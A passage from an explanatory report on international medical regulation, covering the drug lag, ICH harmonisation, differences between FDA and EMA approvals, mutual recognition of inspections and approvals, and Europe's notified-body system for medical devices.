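Critics soon argued that the American law also did harm. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the United States in the decade before the law, and about 16 a year afterwards. He estimated how many would have appeared without the law, attributed the shortfall to it, and concluded that consumers had lost more from missing drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. In the same year, the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United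 States with Britain. He found that nearly four times as many new drugs had become available only in Britain as only in the United States between 1962 and 1971. The American delay in getting new drugs became known as the *drug lag*.

Peltzman's before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the law's effect from other changes, and new drugs also became scarcer in countries that had passed no such law. Wardell's comparison of Britain and America is stronger on this point, because both countries drew on the same science. But a count of available drugs doesn't show whether patients were better off. The heart drug practolol was available in Britain but not in America. It turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. The FDA also reviewed products it had allowed onto the market before 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443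 ineffective.

Whatever its true size, the drug lag harmed the strict country's own patients, and it gave American politicians a reason to speed up or relax approval.

### The International Council for Harmonisation

Manufacturers had a different complaint. They might have to repeat animal studies or trials because two regulators wanted slightly different things. In April 1990 the regulators and the research-based drug companies of the United States, Europe and Japan founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use, or ICH. Its aims include preventing duplicate trials and reducing animal testing without compromising safety, according to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021). ICH produced nearly 30 guidelines in its first decade and had nearly 70 by 2021.

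A guideline goes through five steps. First, a working group of experts from regulators and companies drafts a text, and its leaders sign it. Second, all members, including the industry associations, try to reach consensus on the draft, after which the regulators alone adopt it for consultation. Third, each regulator asks for comments at home, and the working group revises the text. Fourth, the regulators adopt the final version. Fifth, each regulator puts it into effect in its own country. A recent example is the guideline on how companies test a drug's stability, meaning whether it keeps its quality in storage. RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* dates the draft to April 2025 and the final text to 26 November 2026, so consultation and revision took about 19 months.

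ICH cannot force anyone to carry out that last step, but Berman (2012) found that its members had adopted all of its guidelines. They had good reason to, because a regulator that sets different standards makes companies repeat work for its market alone, which may make its patients wait longer for drugs.

ICH's 1996 guideline on good clinical practice sets out the duties of the doctors who run a trial, the company that sponsors it, the monitors who check it and the boards that review its ethics. It also covers reporting and record-keeping, so a regulator in Tokyo reading results from Texas knows who had to check the data. ICH adopted a revised version in January 2025, and in June 2026 it added an annex on newer designs, such as trials that use data from ordinary medical care. The guideline applies to the evidence behind a product, so a company that moves its trials abroad still has to follow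 it to sell in an ICH member's market.

The Common Technical Document, agreed in 2000, gives companies one format for drug applications. It has five parts. One contains local forms and labelling and differs by region, while the other four contain summaries, manufacturing data, animal studies and clinical trials. A company can assemble those four parts once and submit them to American, European and Japanese regulators. But a common format doesn't settle how much evidence is enough or how to weigh a drug's benefits against its risks.

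ICH began admitting outside regulators to its working groups in 2011, but it still had only eight members when it became an association under Swiss law in 2015. China joined in 2017, and by 2018 its regulator had a seat on the management committee, alongside those of Singapore and South Korea. Nigeria and South Africa became members in November 2025, and by June 2026 ICH had 25 members and 43 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). A regulator that wants to join must already apply at least three guidelines, on stability testing, the manufacture of active ingredients and good clinical practice (SBE News, 2025). Newcomers therefore change their rules before they join. Membership then gives them a say in later standards, which they would have to meet anyway if their companies wanted to export.

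### Did the common standards raise protection?

Adopting the ICH guidelines probably raised standards in countries that had weak rules on trials. It is less clear whether the guidelines raised standards for ICH's founding members, and the most detailed criticism concerns tests of whether drugs cause cancer.

Clinical trials are too short to show whether a drug causes cancer over a lifetime, so companies test it on animals. According to *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* (Abraham and Ballinger, 2012), by the late 1970s regulators in North America, Western Europe and Japan all required long-term studies in both rats and mice, typically lasting 18 to 24 months. Although the requirements already matched, the industry and the European and Japanese regulators proposed at ICH to drop the mouse study. The FDA refused, arguing that the most dangerous carcinogens are those that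 affect more than one species. Under a compromise in 1997, a company could replace the long mouse study with a six-month test on genetically engineered mice, although nobody had yet validated that test for the purpose.

Industry then took charge of the validation. Thirty companies provided the core funding for a $35 million programme in 55 laboratories, and all nine members of its steering committee came from industry. The programme tried the new methods on 21 substances, six that cause cancer in humans and 15 that do not. Abraham and Ballinger argue that this mix served companies, whose main worry was false alarms, better than patients, who most need a test that doesn't miss a carcinogen. Six carcinogens is a small sample, since a test that missed one carcinogen in five would still have about a one-in-four chance of catching all six.

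Abraham and Reed argue more broadly, in *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, that regulators and companies at ICH used talk of innovation to justify looser toxicology standards. Regulators and companies describe the same events as a joint effort to improve the science, and they can point to tests that offered little protection. NC3Rs, a British organisation that works to reduce animal experiments, pooled data with AstraZeneca and 17 other companies on a type of study that gave animals a single, potentially lethal dose. These studies did little to identify damage to major organs or to set doses for later research, and other studies already supplied the useful information. The companies provided the data, as they had for the cancer tests, but the example shows that cutting tests does not always reduce safety.

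Abraham and Ballinger's documents and 53 interviews show how the parties chose and checked the new cancer test, but not whether any patients developed cancer because regulators adopted it. Their account is still strong evidence that harmonisation can lower a standard, because the strictest regulator involved resisted and ended up with a weaker standard than it had before.

ICH answers the complaint that industry co-wrote the standards by saying that only regulators vote on guidelines. That answer works better for recent guidelines than for the cancer tests, because ICH gave regulators the final say in 2012, fifteen years after the compromise. Companies also still help to draft each guideline and reach consensus on it before regulators adopt it for consultation, so they influence the text well before the vote. The MSF Access Campaign, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, complained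 of a "creeping privatization" of international rules and of the exclusion of developing countries. The complaint about exclusion has lost some of its force since Nigeria, South Africa and others joined ICH.

### Shared evidence, separate decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and EU regulators decide separately whether to approve a new drug, and their decisions can differ. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses most innovative drugs and makes a recommendation to the European Commission, which grants the authorisation. FDA and EMA officials compared their agencies' decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. The agencies initially agreed on more than 90% of them (Brennan 2019, *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*). Agreement rose to 98% after companies resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination, leaving two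 drugs that were approved only in Europe.

Many of the early disagreements came from procedure. The EMA can pause a review to ask for more data, and it approved more drugs at the first attempt than the FDA. When the FDA approved a drug at the second attempt, the company had usually sent it the additional data the EMA had already seen. The study also looked at drugs that both agencies approved, but for different uses or on different terms. According to the EMA, the most common reason for any divergence was that the agencies drew different conclusions about efficacy, followed by differences in the clinical data they received.

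Regulators can also reach the same decision while disagreeing about the evidence. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined cancer drugs that other regulators approved after the FDA cleared them through a faster route. In 19 of 28 European decisions, the EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed on at least one part of the analysis.

A study of applications made to both agencies leaves out every drug that a company submitted to only one. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) found 347 new drugs from 2013 to 2023 that both agencies had approved, 185 that only the FDA had approved and 42 that only the EMA had approved. These counts overstate how often the agencies disagreed, because few of the drugs approved by only one agency had been refused by the other. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) followed 814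 American approvals of treatments for rare diseases, counting each approved use separately. By the end of 2023, Europe had not authorised 271 of them. The EMA had refused only nine, and companies had withdrawn another 11 applications during review. After allowing for later approvals and for products taken off the market, Ding and colleagues concluded that companies had never applied for about three-quarters of the 271, probably because they expected to earn too little in Europe.

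### The case of aducanumab

Aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, is one of the clearest cases of genuine disagreement between regulators. It removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Biogen stopped two large trials early because they seemed bound to fail. It then reanalysed the data, and the two trials' results conflicted.

In 2021 the FDA granted *accelerated approval*, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for actual benefit. The surrogate was the reduction in amyloid, and Biogen had to run another trial to confirm that patients benefited. The EMA considered the same trials and was not persuaded that less amyloid meant slower decline. It was also concerned about the brain swelling and bleeding seen on some patients' scans, and concluded that the benefits did not outweigh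 the risks.

The FDA and the EMA both accepted that Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab removed amyloid. They disagreed about whether that was enough to begin selling it while the company looked for better evidence. A common dossier could not have settled this, because the answer depends on how much uncertainty a society will accept when patients have few alternatives. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug. The agencies also disagreed about a similar drug, lecanemab, but for a shorter time. The FDA approved it in 2023, and the EMA rejected it before reversing its position in November 2024.

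### Competition on speed

The drug lag dispute eventually changed how the FDA worked. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that fund reviewers, and the FDA commits to performance goals that it renegotiates with the industry every five years. By 2024, fees made up 69.2% of its budget for regulating human drugs. The EMA depends on fees even more, for a projected 91.5% of its 2025 budget, but companies do not get faster reviews in return, and legislation sets its deadlines. Dependence on the industry's money therefore cannot by itself explain why the two agencies work at different speeds. The terms attached to the money may matter more. Lau and Seifert cite research by Mitchell and colleagues suggesting that the repeated negotiations increased the industry's influence and led the FDA to accept weaker data.

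For cancer drugs, Europe now lags behind the United States. Friends of Cancer Research's *Comparison of FDA and EMA Review of Oncology Drugs* looked at 73 drugs that both agencies approved between 2003 and 2016, and 71 of them reached the American market first. The median review took 183 days at the FDA and 356 at the EMA, not counting the time between the EMA's recommendation and the European Commission's final decision. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* found that American approval came a median of 363 days earlier, while the FDA's review was shorter by a median of 269.5 days. Some of the delay in Europe therefore seems to come from companies applying there later.

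The gap is much smaller across all types of medicine. Lau and Seifert found that, on average, the EMA approved drugs about a month later than the FDA. Their calculation covers only drugs that both agencies had approved by the end of the study, so it leaves out drugs the EMA had not yet approved.

These figures show that Congress wanted a faster FDA and got one, but there is little direct evidence that either agency sped up to take business from the other. Unlike a shipowner choosing a flag, a drug company can apply to both agencies, and it usually wants to sell in both markets. A faster agency mainly gains earlier access to drugs for its own patients. Companies did submit 72% of cancer drug applications to the FDA first between 2010 and 2019, according to figures from Lythgoe and colleagues that Lau and Seifert report, but Lythgoe and colleagues attribute this partly to America's larger market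 and higher prices.

Some of that speed comes from accepting less evidence. In the study of 107 applications, the FDA gave accelerated approval to 12 of 25 cancer drugs, while the EMA used its equivalent routes for seven. The EMA often received an application later, which meant a longer wait for European patients, but with longer follow-up or an additional trial it could then grant a standard approval or allow a broader use. *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* counted 93 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had given accelerated approval over 25 years, six of which were later withdrawn. That rate is low, but a drug can stay on sale for years before a trial shows whether it helps patients live longer.

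### From two trials to one

In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher scheme, promising some companies a review within one or two months. In February 2026, FDA commissioner Martin Makary and his deputy Vinay Prasad wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one good trial with supporting evidence would now be the default basis for approval. Five days later, the FDA published draft guidance under which a "plausible mechanism" could support individualised treatments for rare diseases, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

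By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in a single trial. The chance that it appears to work in two independent trials is about 1 in 1,600. A second trial can also expose mistakes in the design or conduct of the first. A single trial can provide equally strong statistical evidence if the regulator requires its result to meet a stricter threshold.

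Makary and Prasad deny that they have relaxed the FDA's standards, according to *FDA to allow one pivotal trial instead of two for drug approval* (Beaney, 2026). They argue that modern methods let a company and the agency concentrate on one high-quality trial. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out that the law has not required two trials since 1997, and many drugs had already reached the market with one. Former FDA officials interviewed for *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The change is probably smaller than the announcement suggested, but it matters for common diseases, where companies can recruit enough patients for a second trial and now have less reason to run one.

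The leaders' stated reasons for the new default were lower costs and faster access. They also predicted a surge in drug development, which BioCentury's *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) calls unlikely. The default also covers foreign applicants, so it gives no firm a reason to move to the United States. It does not bind the EMA. If the EMA wants a second trial of a drug, a company that hopes to sell in both markets will have to run it, and American patients will also benefit from the extra evidence. They do not get that protection when a drug's maker never applies in Europe. In the rare-disease study, such makers were disproportionately small American companies.

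## When do medical regulators accept one another's inspections and approvals?

American law applies to a tablet sold in Boston even if it was made in Ireland. To check the Irish factory, the FDA can send its own inspectors or use the findings of Irish ones. If every importing country sends a team, the same factory is inspected several times for much the same faults, and inspectors have less time for factories that nobody has visited. About 40% of finished medicines on the EU market came from overseas in 2017, and 80% of the makers of their active ingredients were outside the EU, according to EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* (2017).

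Accepting another country's check saves that work, and the two countries don't need identical rules. The danger is regulatory arbitrage. If country A accepts whatever country B approves, a company can get a weak product approved in B and then sell it in A. The size of the danger depends on how much A accepts. The table starts with the arrangement that lets a regulator keep the most independence.

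| What the regulator accepts | What it still decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another authority's inspection report | Whether the factory is good enough, and whether to approve the product | EU-US agreement on drug factories |
| One audit done for several regulators | What to do about the findings, and whether to approve the product | Medical Device Single Audit Program |
| Another regulator's assessment of a product (*reliance*) | Whether to approve the product | Project Orbis; use of WHO-listed authorities |
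| Another regulator's approval (*recognition*) | Whether it has grounds to refuse | EU mutual recognition; part of the British procedure |
| A common authority's decision | Nothing about the approval itself | EU central procedure |

### The 1998 agreement between Europe and the United States

In May 1998 the United States and the European Community signed the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition*, which covered drugs, medical devices, telecommunications equipment and pleasure boats, among other goods. The agreement states that it does not commit either side to accept the other's standards. For drugs, each side would normally endorse the other's reports on whether factories followed good manufacturing practice. But under the rule that FDA (1998) issued to carry out the agreement, the reports had to come from an authority whose regulatory system the importing side had found equivalent.

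The two sides did not complete those findings, and the drug part never took full effect in its original form. When the two sides revived the plan, PharmTech pointed out that the FDA had to assess the authorities of 28 countries, while the Europeans had to assess only one agency.

Several years of joint inspections and shared planning helped build trust, and in 2012 Congress gave the FDA authority to make recognition agreements on drug inspections. The FDA began assessing the European inspectorates in 2014. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo 2019), an account by the FDA official in charge of global policy, describes how FDA experts watched European officials audit each national inspectorate, to see whether its staff could inspect a factory to a standard similar to the FDA's own. Each authority also had to promise to protect confidential information and show that it guarded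 against conflicts of interest about as well as the FDA did.

The FDA could base these audits on an existing system. European inspectorates already audited one another, so American experts could, for example, observe Norwegian and British officials examining Sweden's inspectorate, according to BioPharm International's *EU and US Pledge to Recognize Each Other’s GMP Inspections*.

The revised terms of 2017 also changed the test that the United States applies to European authorities. In the EU's published text, the EU makes an "equivalence assessment" of the FDA, while the FDA makes a "capability assessment" of each European authority. An authority can inspect well even if the law it works under differs from American law, so the new wording probably made agreement easier.

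The agreement took effect in stages. By November 2017 the FDA had cleared eight countries: Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It cleared the others as they passed, with Germany following only in June 2019 and Slovakia last, on 11 July 2019, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). Until then, importers in the EU had to keep testing each batch of American medicine on arrival. American exporters therefore had a reason to want the FDA to finish assessing every country, including those with few factories.

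By December 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. The EU had carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had carried out 14 at the EU's request. These figures show that officials used the agreement, but not how it affected the safety of medicines. The FDA had asked an expert committee to study such agreements around the world, and the committee found, in Abdoo's words, "a surprising lack of data" on how they had worked.

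Both sides have trusted the agreement enough to extend it. The FDA finished assessing the EU's inspectorates for veterinary medicines in May 2026. Since October 2025, European authorities have also been able to use FDA inspections of factories outside the United States, case by case. The agreement still excludes human vaccines and products made from blood plasma, and each side may still inspect in the other's territory in exceptional cases.

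### Why the device part never worked

The medical device section of the 1998 agreement was more ambitious. It covered reports on manufacturers' quality systems for all devices and assessments of some low- and medium-risk devices before sale. Private assessment bodies would do much of this work and had to apply the importing side's rules. A British firm, for instance, would examine a British manufacturer against American requirements.

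The agreement allowed three years for building confidence. When that period ended in December 2001, neither side was ready to list any assessment bodies, so they extended it by two years, according to the FDA's *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002). In the first of those extra years, the FDA confirmed that one British and one German body met its criteria. Its staff did six joint audits with European assessors, and the British body did two inspections alone. In November 2002, the FDA was still asking the American bodies about their legal status and their staff's qualifications.

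At that rate, the two sides would have needed many years to build the system. They also could not begin with the few bodies they trusted, because each side had to list a substantial number before any could start. The revised drug agreement, by contrast, could begin with eight countries while the FDA assessed the rest.

Distrust also played a part. The trade magazine MD+DI reported during the negotiations that FDA enforcement staff privately worried about the agreement's loose wording, and that some in European industry suspected the Americans of playing a tactical game. A later study by the think tank ECIPE, *Addressing the Regulatory Divergences in the Medical Devices Sector*, described past efforts to bring the two device systems together as basically fruitless.

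The assessors are private and paid by manufacturers, whereas public inspectors check drug factories. This difference cannot fully explain the failure, because the FDA now uses reports from private auditors on thousands of device factories.

### One audit for five countries

Those reports come from the Medical Device Single Audit Program, run by the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. An approved auditing firm visits a factory once and checks it against ISO 13485, an international quality standard, and the requirements of each country where the manufacturer sells. All five regulators can use the report. The regulators share the work of assessing the auditing firms, partly by watching them conduct audits.

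The program started slowly. Halfway through its pilot, it had attracted 45 manufacturers against a target of 330, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Report*. By the end of 2016 it covered 158 sites. *Using MDSAP in reliance* (Ishibashi, 2026) reports that by early 2026 it covered 7,357 sites and its auditors had worked in 82 countries. FDA figures from the same workshop give a slightly higher total of 7,646.

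Canada is probably the main reason for the growth. It replaced its own audit scheme with the new one in 2018 and 2019, and manufacturers now need the single audit to get a Canadian device licence. According to the consultancy Emergo by UL, a manufacturer with a certificate for one member country must have the audit cover any other member country where it sells. A company that joins to sell in Canada therefore produces a report that American and Japanese regulators can also use. Canada's market is much smaller than America's, but its place-of-sale rule changed what companies do worldwide because meeting it cost them little and could spare them other inspections.

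Regulators rely on the reports to different degrees. The FDA can remove participating factories from its list for routine inspections, but it still sends investigators when a report raises concerns. Companies in the program accounted for 37% of the device entries in American import records for 2025, and 59% of those in the highest risk class. Brazil uses the reports to grant the manufacturing certificates it requires for riskier devices. South Korea, an affiliate member, waived its own first visit in 40 cases in 2025, but it still visits the factory if the audit found one fault of the most serious grade or two of the next grade.

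Ishibashi presented a 2024 Japanese survey in which 85% of respondents said the program had reduced on-site audits and 67.5% saw a cost benefit. The EU takes part only as an observer, so a manufacturer that sells there still needs separate European certification. Each country also still decides whether to admit a device.

### Sharing the review of a medicine

Regulators can share the assessment of a medicine as well as the inspection of its factory. The FDA began Project Orbis in May 2019 so that several countries could review promising cancer drugs at the same time. After the first joint review, the United States, Australia and Canada simultaneously approved a drug combination for advanced womb cancer that September. Brazil, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland have since joined.

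In a joint review, the agencies hold regular calls, share the FDA's data analysis and show one another their questions before sending them to the company. Each agency then makes its own decision on its own timetable, according to FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions*. In the first joint review, Canada approved a slightly different use from the other two countries.

By September 2024 the FDA had approved 101 Orbis applications, and at least one partner had also approved 88 of them. Canada had approved 70 and Australia 64. These figures come from *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025), a review whose authors include employees of the drug company Eli Lilly. According to the review, only a third of the approvals were for new drugs, while most extended the use of existing ones. In the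 most common type of Orbis application, the company applies to the partner after the FDA has approved the drug. The partner receives the FDA's analysis but takes no part in its review meetings, so the arrangement is closer to relying on the FDA's review than to reviewing the drug jointly.

Orbis seems to save time mainly by getting companies to apply sooner. In Australia, the gap between applying to the FDA and applying to the Australian regulator was 395 days shorter for Orbis drugs than for other cancer drugs, but the Australian review took 23 days longer. In Canada, the gap was 165 days shorter and the review 77 days shorter. Part of the difference may arise because the FDA picks important drugs, which companies would probably hurry to other markets anyway. But late applications are a large part of the delay outside the United States, so a scheme that brings them forward can help patients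 even if no regulator works faster.

Project Orbis works only if companies want to sell in the partner countries. The number of Orbis approvals fell from 23 in 2024 to 19 in 2025, according to the FDA's annual reports on cancer drugs. In *Project Orbis Participation in the Context of Evolving U.S. Drug Pricing Policies*, the consultants Ringger and Wissinger suggest that the fall is linked to American plans to tie drug prices to those in other rich countries. Under those plans, launching a drug early at a low price in Canada could reduce what a company earns in the United States. They warn that the recent data are immature, and a fall of four could easily be chance.

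Poorer countries have difficulty knowing whose assessments to trust, because a small agency can't send experts to observe 28 inspectorates. The World Health Organization has therefore evaluated regulators for all countries since March 2022 and published a list of those that meet its standards. The list had 36 authorities by May 2024 and 39 after the WHO added Canada, Japan and Britain in August 2025, according to EMPHNET's *WHO designates new WHO-Listed Authorities, strengthening global access to quality-assured medical products*. Australia and Indonesia have since joined. Indonesia was the first middle-income country to qualify with a stand-alone agency.

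The length of the list shows how many regulators have qualified, not how often others use their work. The WHO's first list for medical devices, published in July 2026, is also provisional. The WHO chose the 12 regulators on it based on their standing in international bodies and has not yet formally evaluated them for the role.

### Britain's recognition procedure

Few sizeable regulators also accept another's approval. Skerritt and colleagues count only Mexico, Britain and New Zealand. Since January 2024, companies have been able to apply to Britain's regulator, the MHRA, with the same file they used to get a drug approved by one of several foreign regulators, including the FDA and the EMA. The MHRA promises a decision in 60 days under Route A and in 110 days under Route B, which is for harder cases.

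The MHRA's International Recognition Procedure gives foreign approvals only limited recognition. Route A excludes the first drug of a new type, treatments for rare diseases, and drugs with only conditional approval abroad, the cases where regulators are most likely to disagree. The MHRA can also move an application to Route B if it finds a major objection that the company can't resolve in time. The EU does not accept British approvals in return.

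*A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure*, by Wang, Zhang and Uddin, reports that by May 2025 the MHRA had decided 456 applications under the procedure, covering only 25 new active substances. Fourteen of these substances went through Route B. Eleven of the fourteen relied on an EMA decision and reached the EU market before the British one. The other three relied on American or Canadian decisions and reached the British market first.

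Recognition can take longer than a full British assessment. According to MHRA (2026), the median decision in September 2026 took 60 days by Route A and 109 by Route B, while the agency's own full assessment of a new active substance took a median of 86. A single month may cover only a few drugs, and the drugs on each route differ. Citeline's *UK MHRA* reports that the agency also wants to assess at least half of innovative treatments itself. It has good reason to, because a regulator that only endorsed others' approvals would in time lose the staff who could question them.

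### Choosing a country inside the EU

EU members have given up more independence than any other group of countries. An authorisation through the *central procedure*, run by the EMA and the European Commission, is valid in every member state. Companies must use it for biotechnology medicines and for new drugs against cancer, HIV, diabetes and rare diseases, among others.

Many other medicines, including most generics, go through national agencies under *mutual recognition*. A company obtains approval in one country, the reference state, and then asks others to recognise it. Those countries have 90 days to respond and may refuse only if they see a potential serious risk to public health. If the countries can't agree, the EMA's scientific committee examines the dispute and the Commission makes a decision that binds them all. In a similar route introduced later, the company applies to all the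 countries at once and one of them leads the assessment.

The binding decision at the end is essential. Under an earlier scheme that began in the 1970s, governments were supposed to take account of one another's approvals but could object freely. They objected almost every time, and the resulting opinions were not binding.

A company choosing its reference state is rather like a shipowner choosing a flag. National agencies earn fees for leading an assessment, and they have competed for the work largely on speed, which gives them a reason to hurry even though they can miss things by doing so. But there is little direct evidence that companies sought out lenient countries, and they have less to gain from doing so than shipowners do. A weak assessment invites objections from other states, which would use up the time the company hoped to save. The reference state's own patients also usually take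 the drug, whereas few of a flag state's citizens live near the ship. Companies also have innocent reasons for their choices, such as an agency's experience with similar products. And they can't choose a national assessor for many of the riskiest new drugs, because the central procedure is compulsory for them.

### What made acceptance possible

Regulators have accepted one another's findings of fact more readily than one another's judgements. Competent regulators should agree on whether a factory keeps proper records, but they may disagree on whether an uncertain benefit justifies selling a drug, as the FDA and the EMA did over aducanumab. The most widely used arrangements leave each country to decide whether to approve a drug, and even Britain's procedure excludes the most disputable drugs from its fastest route. Only the EU regularly binds governments to decisions they might have opposed,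 and it has shared laws and institutions to enforce them.

Acceptance also depended on someone assessing the inspectors, and on a way to begin before those assessments were complete. The revised drug agreement had both. The 1998 device agreement had a plan for the assessments but no way to begin before they were complete. The two agreements also covered different products and relied on different inspectors, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The Single Audit Program offers limited evidence that acceptance can work for devices and with private auditors, since it succeeded with both once regulators shared the vetting.

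However, trust alone did not bring manufacturers into the Single Audit Program. They stayed away from the pilot and joined when Canada required the audit. Under the drug agreement, exporters benefited from the end of batch testing once the FDA had cleared every country. A voluntary scheme without such a benefit may satisfy the regulators who designed it but attract few companies.

Political disputes can end an arrangement that works. Switzerland and the EU had recognised each other's device certificates for almost two decades when new EU device rules took effect on 26 May 2021. The EU would update the agreement only as part of a wider settlement with Switzerland, and the Swiss government broke off talks on that settlement the same day. Mutual recognition of devices lapsed, although nobody had found that Swiss checks had worsened. Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives inside the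 EU and change their labels to keep selling there. Switzerland continued to accept devices certified in the EU because its hospitals needed them.

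## Did Europe's lighter device rules undercut American ones?

Medical devices, which range from sticking plasters to heart valves, are a good place to check whether lax rules in one big market weaken the rules in another. The United States and the European Union both rely on public agencies that ask for much the same evidence for medicines, but they built very different systems for devices, and the device part of their 1998 agreement never aligned them. Until the EU tightened its law in 2017, a company could usually sell a high-risk implant in Europe with less evidence than it needed in America. Both markets were large and rich, and many of the same companies sold in both.

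### Two routes to market

In the United States, the FDA oversees devices itself, but it examines only some of them closely. About two-thirds of newly marketed devices, such as stethoscopes, are exempt from formal evaluation (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*). Most moderate-risk devices, such as CT scanners, take a route called 510(k). The manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and usually needs no clinical trial. The riskiest devices are supposed to get full premarket approval, which requires trial evidence of safety and effectiveness. Only about 1% of newly marketed devices go through it.

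In Europe, a manufacturer of pacemakers or artificial hips paid a notified body, usually a private firm, to assess its product. If the product passed, the manufacturer could put the CE mark on it and sell it in every EU country. National governments appointed the notified bodies, and by 2013 there were 75 of them (Mohn and Zehnder, 2023, *Medical device regulation (MDR) from a dental perspective*). A French company could use a body in Prague or Budapest instead of a French one if it expected a cheaper or quicker certificate there.

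A company seeking approval for a medicine can similarly choose a reference country, but the other countries can object before the medicine goes on sale there. Device certificates had no such step, so choosing a lenient notified body did not delay the manufacturer later. Surgeons saw the same CE mark whichever body had certified the device.

The two systems also set different requirements for the riskiest devices. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) explains that Europe's notified bodies certified safety, while the FDA also required proof of effectiveness, often from large randomised trials. It compares the European evidence to the small early trials of a new drug, and the extra American evidence to the large final trials that show whether the drug works. Kramer and colleagues describe a somewhat broader European test, in which a device had to work as intended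 and its benefits had to outweigh its risks. Even so, a stent (a mesh tube that holds a narrowed artery open) could reach European patients before anyone had shown that it helped them more than an older model.

The FDA was less demanding in practice than this contrast suggests. Researchers who examined 123 studies of 78 heart devices approved by the strictest route between 2000 and 2007 found that only 27% of the studies assigned patients to treatments at random. About two-thirds of the applications relied on a single study. Between 2003 and 2007, the FDA also cleared 228 submissions for devices in its highest risk class through the less strict 510(k) route.

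One weakness of the 510(k) route is that a new device can share the faults of the older one it resembles. Gandjour (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*, cites an American study of 156 devices that had the most serious kind of recall. Manufacturers had won clearance for 44.1% of them by comparing them to devices that already had such a recall on their record. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, called for an end to the route, according to *From Registry to Reality*. America's reputation for strictness therefore depends mainly on how the FDA treated the small share of devices that needed full approval.

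### A fake hip and a real fraud

In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* sought European certification for an artificial hip they had invented, the Changi TMH. They based it on a metal-on-metal model that had been recalled worldwide over safety concerns, and they stated in their dossier that tests had shown the hip produced potentially toxic levels of metal in the body. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), the hip nevertheless passed as having an acceptable design for use in patients across Europe.

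The bodies competed on price, speed and the success rates they promised. A certificate cost between €2,750 and €50,000, and annual checks were extra. Some bodies were willing to skip crucial tests, and only a few said they would insist on a clinical study. An official at ITC, a Czech body, told the reporters that it was "not on the side of patients", and later said that it had acted fully within the law. EVPU, in Slovakia, said it was willing to "cross the line" and advise on the application it was assessing, although European law banned notified bodies from consulting for their clients. An employee of a Turkish body called certification a "money making business", and a Hungarian body said its clients rarely if ever failed. In South Korea, the reporters found three legally separate companies under one umbrella organisation. One did certification work, and the other two advised manufacturers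 on entering foreign markets.

Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, replied in *Telegraph article concerning potentially dangerous medical implants* that the investigation had raised serious questions about three bodies. It maintained that the system had met its objectives but conceded that it "needs improvements". It noted that the number of bodies had almost doubled since the system began. Team-NB's members agreed to consider making a voluntary code of conduct compulsory for members.

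Three is about a fifth of the 14 bodies the reporters approached. A manufacturer needed only one certificate, so the quality of the worst body mattered more than the average. Even if 72 of 75 bodies were strict, a company with a bad hip implant could take it to one of the other three and then sell it in every EU country. The reporters never put an implant on sale, though, and collected mostly quotations and remarks. Their evidence shows that a company could shop for a lenient assessor, but not how many had done so.

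Two years earlier, a real fraud had come to light at the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which had filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone. The implants were more likely to rupture and could cause inflammation, and the scandal affected hundreds of thousands of women around the world. PIP's notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system. But TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived.

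The PIP case is weaker evidence against Europe's rules on clinical trials than it may seem, because a company willing to lie could have used proper silicone in a trial and switched to the cheap kind afterwards. Inspectors would have had a better chance of catching the fraud if they had come unannounced or tested implants from hospital stocks. But a notified body had little commercial reason to do either, because a client who disliked its methods could move to another.

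### Did more devices fail in Europe?

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received the CE mark between 2005 and 2010. They searched public databases up to January 2016 for safety alerts and recalls. They found at least one for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27%) and 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%).

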